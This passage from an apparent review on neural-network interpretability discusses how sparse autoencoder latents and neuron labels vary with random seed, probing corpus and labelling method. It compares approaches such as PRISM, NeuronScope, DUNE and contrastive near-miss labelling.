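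Even within a single corpus, the choice of training examples can affect the dictionary. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on randomly chosen activations with autoencoders trained on activations chosen to be as different from one another as possible. The varied selection led to higher automated interpretability scores in 79% of comparisons, but the random selection gave better reconstructions.

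### The effect of the random seed

Two dictionaries trained on identical data can still differ, as Shabalin and Piotrowski's pairs of transcoders did, because training starts from random weights that depend on a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of autoencoders with different seeds on the same text in the same order. They then matched each latent in one dictionary with a latent in the other so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7.

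Dictionaries trained with different seeds shared only 30% of their latents for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents per dictionary, and 42% for the small Pythia model, with 32,768. Among nine dictionaries for the Pythia model, each trained with a different seed, about 35% of the latents in one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Some of the unshared latents had good labels. One, with a score of 0.865, responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its closest match in the other dictionary had a vague label about single characters inside longer words. Someone who used only that other dictionary might never learn that the network's activations contain a pattern for these citations.

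Seed dependence also complicates comparisons between corpora. If changing the seed alone replaces more than half of the latents, a difference between one Pile dictionary and one chat dictionary can't be due entirely to the text. Kissane and colleagues' result is more convincing than a count of changed latents because they compared both dictionaries with a known direction, though training dictionaries with several seeds per corpus would have made it stronger.

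The overlap between seeds depends on the dictionary's training text. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) suspected that dictionaries become less stable when this text is unlike what the model learned from, so they trained dictionaries on text the model had generated. In Pythia 2.8B, 29% of latents were shared between seeds with this text, compared with 13% to 22% for three collections of instructions and answers. But in nine of ten comparisons on other models, ordinary web text gave slightly more overlap than self-generated text. In the largest model, Llama 3.1 8B, the overlap was about 10% with any of the texts.

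#### Can dictionaries be made more consistent?

*Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should routinely measure consistency between seeds and that good design can make it high. TopK autoencoders for language models scored about 0.80 on the paper's measure, the average cosine similarity between the directions of paired latents.

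This doesn't contradict the figure of 30%, because the average similarity doesn't determine how many latents are shared. An average of 0.80 is possible if every pair has a similarity of 0.80, or if a third of the pairs are identical and the rest are just under 0.7. With a threshold of 0.7, all the latents would be shared in the first case and only a third in the second.

Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect consistency. Suppose every input is a combination of exactly k features, and no two such combinations produce the same activations. If two dictionaries reconstruct a sufficiently varied set of inputs perfectly, using k latents each time, they must contain the same directions, apart from their order and scale. The theorem guarantees that a suitable set exists with

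n = k × (number of ways to choose k latents)²

inputs. For a dictionary of 16,384 latents with only two active at a time, n is about 3.6 × 10¹⁶. Fewer inputs may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Song and colleagues accept that nobody can check this condition on real data, so they treat high consistency in language models as an empirical finding.

They also ran experiments on artificial data with known features. When the dictionary had as many latents as there were features, a TopK autoencoder recovered the features with an average similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for a standard autoencoder. With twice as many latents as features, the TopK autoencoder still recovered them well (0.95), but two runs agreed less with each other (0.77). With a tenth as many latents as features, recovery fell to 0.75 and agreement between runs fell to 0.60. Nobody knows how many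 features a real language model has, so we can't tell which of these cases applies.

On real models, TopK autoencoders seem less stable across seeds than ReLU autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose found this, and so did Gerasimov and colleagues, who trained 96 TopK dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 with different seeds. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. With a standard ReLU autoencoder, only 0.3% of latents reappeared that rarely, but the autoencoder explained less of the variance (0.833 versus 0.892).

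More training data makes a dictionary's latents more stable, up to a point. Ghosh and colleagues compared dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B with one trained on 500 million tokens. The share of latents that closely matched was 2% for a dictionary trained on 5 million tokens and 29% for one trained on 50 million. But in Gerasimov and colleagues' main setup, about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

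Losing the unstable latents may not matter much. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing them degraded the reconstruction and the model's predictions far less than removing a quarter as many stable latents. The labels of unstable latents were also more often about spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of them, compared with 11% of the labels of stable latents.

The directions of the unstable latents changed from run to run, but together they covered much the same region of the hidden space, so these latents aren't pure noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 20 features lay in a plane. The autoencoders found the plane but learned different directions within it. Such a latent is a bit like an entry of BERT's hidden state, since it lies in a real region but its direction there is largely arbitrary.

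Gerasimov and colleagues built a more stable dictionary by collecting latents from several runs and keeping those that reappeared most often. It explained nearly as much of the variance as an ordinary one. But every run used the same text, so a latent could appear in all 96 dictionaries and still be missing from one trained on another corpus.

### Labels that claim too much

Even if a latent is stable and the dictionary was trained on broad text, the latent's label can depend on the texts the labeller read. In the comparison by van der Ben and colleagues, changing the corpus made latents' labels less similar, although using different examples from the same corpus accounted for perhaps half of the change.

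Karne's experiment with English, Russian and Serbian sentences shows how a label can be accurate but too broad. The latents came from Gemma 3 27B and had labels that described content. They responded to both an English sentence and a reworded Russian version of it. The table shows how often they did not respond to other versions of the same sentence.

| Layer (of 62) | English, reworded | Russian, original wording | Serbian, Latin letters | Serbian, Cyrillic letters |
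|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

In layer 53, the latents missed the Serbian versions about four times as often as the reworded English ones. One latent labelled "Olympic athletes" responded to the English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian versions of a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier, but not to the Cyrillic Serbian version.

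The fourfold gap probably exaggerates the problem, because Karne selected the latents in a way that favours English and Russian. Comparing the two Serbian scripts is fairer, because Karne used neither to select the latents. A program can convert one script into the other exactly, so the words and meaning are identical. The latents missed Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as Latin letters in layer 53, but about equally often in layer 16.

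Karne also ruled out some simpler explanations. Native speakers checked the paraphrases and corrected those that changed the meaning or sounded unnatural. Labels from two different language models gave nearly the same results. In a manual check of some of the latents that missed a sentence, the labels mostly fitted the latents' own top examples. Including latents with labels about spelling or grammar barely changed the miss rates. So the main problem seems to be that the latents respond to a narrower range of text than their labels suggest.

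The test used only the last token of each sentence, so a latent that was inactive on that token may have been active earlier in the sentence. Karne also didn't relabel the latents from a Serbian corpus, so the study doesn't show what labels they would have received from one.

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) is more encouraging. It tested labels written from chatbot conversations on three other kinds of text: The Pile, abstracts of biology papers, and GPT-5's replies to users. A language model judged which documents fitted each label, and the paper compared these judgements with the documents that activated the latent. For autoencoders on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, the agreement was about the same across the kinds of text.

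But for each kind of text, the test included only latents active in more than 10% of the documents. This leaves out rare latents, such as one for a particular kind of court citation, and latents that are common in conversations but rarely active elsewhere. Similar average agreement also doesn't show that each latent would get the same label from biology abstracts as from conversations, since the paper doesn't compare the old and new labels directly.

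## Do broader probing and multiple labels remove the dependence?

Researchers can keep the neurons, rather than replace them with latents, and change how they label them. They can probe with more datasets, look at weaker activations, include inputs that fail to activate the neuron, or write several labels. Each change fixes a fault in the usual procedure. But the labels still depend on which inputs the researcher chose, and none of the changes shows by itself why a neuron's label changed with the dataset.

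### Pooling datasets

The simplest change is to pool several datasets and take the top examples from the mixture, as Choi and colleagues did with chats and web pages. But if one dataset activates the neuron more strongly than the others, its examples fill the whole list, as the court records did for the invented neuron. In BERT, one corpus would fill the list in most comparisons between two corpora.

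Taking the top ten examples from each dataset separately solves this. The invented neuron would then get ten citations, ten baking instructions and ten timetables, and a labeller would see all three features. Separate lists help less when one dataset contains several features. An encyclopaedia covers both law and cookery, so the stronger feature could fill its top ten too.

Separate lists can also produce labels for datasets that barely activate the neuron, because every dataset has a top ten. A collection of poems might reach only 0.05 on the invented neuron, and someone would still find a theme in the ten strongest poems. Researchers should therefore record the maximum activation next to each label, such as "court citations, up to 1.0" and "train timetables, up to 0.6". A label with a maximum of 0.05 is probably not worth keeping.

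### Sampling weaker activations

Some recent projects on latents no longer rely only on the strongest examples. Kim and colleagues divide a latent's activating examples into four groups by strength and take five from each. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a similar procedure that takes five examples from each group, plus up to ten top examples.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that labels based on top examples are concise and specific but miss much of the activation range, while labels based on the whole range are too broad. This would be expected for a polysemantic neuron, because a labeller who may write only one label for a mixture of citations, baking instructions and timetables has to choose something like "factual text".

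Taking equal numbers from each quarter of the activating inputs also favours common features. If timetables made up 1% of the text that activates the invented neuron, a sample of 20 would include at least one timetable only 18% of the time (1 − 0.99²⁰). Sampling by dataset helps with this bias and with the bias of top examples towards the strongest feature, as long as the missing feature is common in one of the datasets.

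Checking a label over the whole range takes many ratings because most inputs are uninformative. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) describes a way to reduce that number for images by oversampling those most likely to affect the score, then giving each of them less weight to compensate. This needed about 30 times fewer ratings than uniform sampling for a similar error.

### Writing inputs instead of searching for them

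A more radical option is to generate text instead of searching a corpus for it. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained a copy of the language model Qwen3.6-27B to write text that activates a given direction in the original model's hidden state. The copy's reward was the highest cosine similarity between the direction and the original model's hidden state over the last 16 tokens of the text.

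Generating texts can reach activations that a corpus search misses. Eight generated texts per latent activated 89% of the autoencoder latents tested, and for 30% of latents they produced stronger activations than the strongest corpus example. De Schamphelaere and colleagues also tested directions that they had built from texts about known concepts. A language model picked the right concept out of ten for 95.8% of these directions when it saw eight generated texts, and for 61.4% when it saw the eight best excerpts from a corpus of 10 million tokens.

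However, labels for latents were worse when the labeller read generated texts instead of corpus excerpts, and the generated texts were less varied. The reward probably contributes to this, since it is highest for text that best matches the direction. For a neuron with three features, all eight texts would usually be about the strongest one, which is the same problem as with pooling.

The method doesn't fully remove the dependence on data either. The copy learned from English web text and the directions of an autoencoder for English. It still beat a search of the relevant corpus in 12 of 21 other languages and subjects, but not in the other nine.

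### Adding near misses

A neuron's top examples often share a feature that the neuron doesn't respond to. If a neuron responds to cartons and the dataset has many pictures of cats in cartons, the label may be "cat". Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026) address this in *Contrastive Semantic Projection* by finding, for each top picture, the most similar picture that activates the neuron less than average.

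They use the near misses twice. First, they show a vision-language model nine top pictures and nine near misses, and ask what the first group has that the second lacks. This produces candidate labels. They then choose among the candidates with CLIP, which turns pictures and words into comparable lists of numbers. If p is the list for a top picture and n the list for its near miss, both scaled to length 1, they compute

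v = p − γ(p·n)n,

where γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 1, this removes everything in p that lies along n. The chosen label is the one closest to a weighted average of v over all the pairs.

The researchers tested each label by having an image generator draw pictures of it and measuring how strongly the pictures activated the neuron. The table shows these activations for 200 channels of ResNet-50, as a percentage of each channel's highest activation on real pictures. The first three methods choose labels without using near misses.

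| Method for choosing the label | Candidates: a fixed list of names | Candidates: the list plus labels written using near misses |
|---|---|---|
| SemanticLens | 28.2% | 34.1% |
| Linear Explanations | 31.0% | 35.2% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 31.1% | 38.9% |
| Contrastive Semantic Projection | 34.4% | 41.2% |

The gains are moderate, and the standard errors are about two percentage points. Linear Explanations did best on a different measure, the correlation between label and activation over all pictures. So near misses seem to help most with describing what strongly activates a channel.

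Nearly all the top pictures for one latent contained a spider, but the near misses included spiders and insects without webs, so the method correctly changed the label to "spider web". For another latent, the other methods chose "elephant". Its near misses were other animals from the same habitat, so the subtraction removed most of the animal content and wrongly changed the label to "elephant tree", which is a plant.

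Specialised datasets make this failure more likely. In a set of skin photographs, the average similarity between top pictures and near misses was 0.96. At that similarity, full subtraction leaves a list only √(1 − 0.96²) = 0.28 times its original length, so it also removes most of the useful information. Setting γ to 0.5 worked much better on this dataset.

Near misses mainly correct labels that are too broad, but a label that changes with the dataset is often too narrow. For the pet neuron, a bear can rule out "animal", but no near miss can show that "dog" is too narrow. The method also pushes the labeller towards finer detail, which could make labels differ more between datasets. We don't know whether this happens, because Bouanani and colleagues didn't relabel any neurons from a second dataset.

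### Writing several labels

If a neuron has several features, the obvious solution is to give it several labels. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, do this in three steps:

1. They run the web corpus C4 through the model in excerpts of 512 tokens. For each neuron, they take 1,000 excerpts spread evenly over the top 1% of its average activations.
2. They convert each excerpt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and sort the excerpts into five clusters.
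3. For each cluster, they show the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro the 20 excerpts with the highest activations, with the most active words marked, and ask for a short label.

To score a label, they have Gemini write ten texts that fit it. They then compare the neuron's activations on these texts with its activations on 1,000 unrelated ones. The score, called AUC, is the probability that a text written for the label activates the neuron more than an unrelated text, with 0.5 being chance level.

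Two other checks used deliberately bad labels. In one, Gemini labeled clusters of random sentences. In the other, each neuron received other neurons' labels. The results are for 60 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL.

| Labels | Best of the five | Average of the five |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Written from random sentences | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Taken from other neurons | 0.65 | 0.52 |

OpenAI's single labels for these neurons scored 0.64. Kopf and colleagues conclude that PRISM is more accurate because it scored 0.85, but that is the score for the best of five PRISM labels, compared with only one from OpenAI's method. Picking the best of five raises the score from 0.52 to 0.65 even when the labels come from other neurons. The average PRISM label scored 0.65, about the same as OpenAI's.

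It is fairer to compare 0.85 with the 0.65 to 0.68 that the bad labels scored. The gap suggests that at least one of the five labels usually describes something real. The other four have less support. If a neuron had five features, texts written for any of its labels should activate it, and the average score should be close to the best. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average label scored 0.52, barely better than guessing.

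PRISM also gives some reason not to sample very weak activations. When Kopf and colleagues took excerpts from the whole top quarter of activations, the labels scored as well as before. Labels written from the bottom quarter scored 0.69 at best, about the same as labels written from random sentences.

The main example in the PRISM paper is neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI had listed as possibly having a single meaning. PRISM's labels for it include quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles ("a" and "an") before nouns. Phrases such as "a dozen", "an hour" and "a wonderful experience" connect these seemingly unrelated labels, because each begins with an indefinite article. The neuron could respond just to the article, with the other labels describing what tends to surround it.

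#### Letting the data set the number of labels

*NeuronScope* describes a method that lets the number of labels vary between neurons. GPT-4o first writes broad descriptions of a neuron's top examples, then splits them into single conditions, such as "activates on the symbol #". The clustering algorithm HDBSCAN groups similar conditions and determines the number of groups. GPT-4o then rewrites one description from each group up to five times, keeping versions that better predict the neuron's activations.

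The method produced an average of 4.5 to 5.5 labels per neuron in the tested layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. Rewriting raised the correlation between predicted and actual activations by about 0.05 to 0.10. In Llama's layer 5, for example, it rose from 0.453 to 0.508. The baseline was the same method without rewriting, with the same number of labels, so the tests support rewriting but give little evidence about whether several labels are better than one.

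The number of labels is also hard to interpret. It depends on how many conditions GPT-4o lists, and HDBSCAN's standard settings never return exactly one group. For neuron 8893 in layer 5 of Llama, the final six labels are all about program code, and three of them are about comments or the symbol "#". The final list doesn't include the original description about words like "calculate" and "compute", which was the best candidate for an unrelated feature.

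### Do separate clusters mean separate features?

PRISM gives every neuron five labels, whatever the neuron responds to, so Kopf and colleagues measure how similar the five labels are. One neuron got "units of time" or something similar for almost every cluster, and they reasonably treat it as having one meaning. One of the team also labelled six neurons' clusters by hand and rated how varied they were, and these ratings largely agreed with the automatic measure.

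But this measures whether the labels are similar according to another language model. "Dogs" and "cats" would count as similar, while "court citations" and "baking instructions" would count as different, even for the invented twin neuron, whose single feature is "formulaic writing". Bad labels also vary. The labels for a Llama neuron were often nearly as different from one another as labels from different neurons. Kopf and colleagues take this as a sign of diverse features, but the average Llama label scored close to chance, so many of the labels may be wrong.

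Neuron 12085 in layer 5 of Llama shows how several labels can make one feature look like several. Choi and colleagues' method labelled it as the names of certain American cities, such as Corvallis, Auburn and Rolla, often near the name of a university. *NeuronScope* lists three labels instead: the word "Rolla", towns linked to notable institutions, and names of populated places anywhere in the world. Each label roughly includes the one before it. The neuron probably has one broad feature, place names, and responds more strongly to some towns than to others.

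A chance baseline could help if it is suitable. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (Gupta and Kumar, 2025) measures how well a channel's 50 top image patches separate into clusters, and compares the result with randomly rotated copies of the same data. Rotation doesn't change the distances between points, so the copies have essentially the same clusters as the original. The method also tries only two to five clusters, so it can't detect when there is just one. Channels known to carry a single broad feature would make a better baseline.

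*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) clusters a neuron's top examples by what caused the activation rather than by appearance. Before the nonlinear function, the activation is a sum of terms wⱼqⱼ, where qⱼ is the activation of input j and wⱼ is its weight. The method computes these terms for each example and groups examples whose terms are similar. Pictures of dogs and violins should form separate groups if different inputs drive the neuron for each. The method then divides the neuron's weights among several smaller units whose activations add up exactly to the original neuron's activation.

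They tested this on the 768 coordinates in the last layer of the image network DINOv2. The new units' top pictures were much more alike than those of the original coordinates, with a coherence score of 64.9 compared with 36.2. The network's accuracy stayed at 84.3%, while the sparse autoencoders they tested lowered it, in most cases by about two percentage points.

DUNE's split is better evidence than clusters of text because it reflects how the network computes the activation, but it doesn't show whether the neuron represents one broad feature or several unrelated ones. A neuron for pets might get its input from a dog detector and a cat detector, and DUNE would split it just as it would split a neuron for dogs and violins. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to test the neuron on new inputs, such as a rabbit.

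Bağcı and colleagues also note that the probing dataset determines which concepts their method can find, and Kopf and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation for PRISM. Giving a neuron several labels doesn't make up for missing inputs. If someone ran PRISM on the three pooled corpora from the earlier example, the top 1% would be 30 sentences, all court citations. PRISM would give the neuron five labels for five kinds of citation and none for baking or timetables.

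### When does the list of labels end?

For a neuron with a few features, adding datasets should eventually stop producing new labels. For an arbitrary direction, it may never stop in practice. Suppose a neuron has N equally strong features and each new dataset brings out one of them at random. After n datasets, the expected number of different labels is

N(1 − (1 − 1/N)ⁿ).

The table compares one broad feature, three unrelated features, and a random direction in a 768-dimensional space. The effective number of features for the random direction was about 256.

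| Datasets | One broad feature | Three features | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.9 | 9.8 |
| 40 | 1 | 3.0 | 37.1 |

With only four corpora, as in the BERT study, it is hard to tell whether a neuron responds to three features or is a random direction, but the difference would be obvious with 40. Nobody seems to have labelled neurons separately on that many datasets, although it would take fairly little work with automated labelling.

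The first column assumes that the labeller recognises the broad feature every time. If the labeller gives narrower labels such as "dogs", "cats" and "hamsters", the list for a pet neuron will keep growing too. A growing list therefore suggests an arbitrary direction only if the labels have nothing in common.

Long lists are also hard to use. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 people which concepts from a list appeared in photographs. People recognised 72% of the concepts present when the list had eight entries, but 57% when it had 32. Those lists explained a network's predictions rather than single neurons, but someone checking a neuron against 37 labels would probably do no better.

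### Which data should researchers use?

Ramaswamy and colleagues advise probing with data like the training data. This makes sense if the aim is to find out what a neuron represents, because training on that data gave the neuron its role. Its response to very different inputs may be an accident that nothing in training would have corrected.

The advice is hard to follow, as they acknowledge. Their methods need pictures with labelled concepts, and few such datasets exist. Methods in which a language model writes the labels don't need such datasets, but many developers don't publish their training data. A chat model also learns from web text first and conversations later, so no single corpus resembles all of its training data.

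The advice also doesn't suit every purpose. A hospital that wants to know when a neuron will be active on its patients' records needs a label that works on those records, even if such text was rare in training. A safety researcher studying a chat model would want to include harmful requests, even if they were rare there too.

The best compromise is to use both kinds of data and keep them separate. Researchers can take the main label from a broad sample of text like the training data, then check whether it holds on a sample from the intended use. If it doesn't, they can report two labels, each with its dataset and typical activation. Reporting both doesn't explain why the labels differ, but it helps keep readers from applying neuron 221's song label to an encyclopaedia.

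Researchers can't choose between datasets just by comparing label scores. van der Ben and colleagues scored the labels of the same latents on four corpora, using the correlation between predicted and actual activations. The average score in Pythia-160M stayed between 0.57 and 0.71 across the corpora, but the ten best latents on The Pile and the ten best on C4 overlapped less than two random selections would, although both corpora contain general web text. The overlap was only slightly higher between two random draws of examples from the same corpus. A high score for one label on one dataset may therefore be mostly luck, and van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the scoring on new draws and reporting the corpus along with the result.
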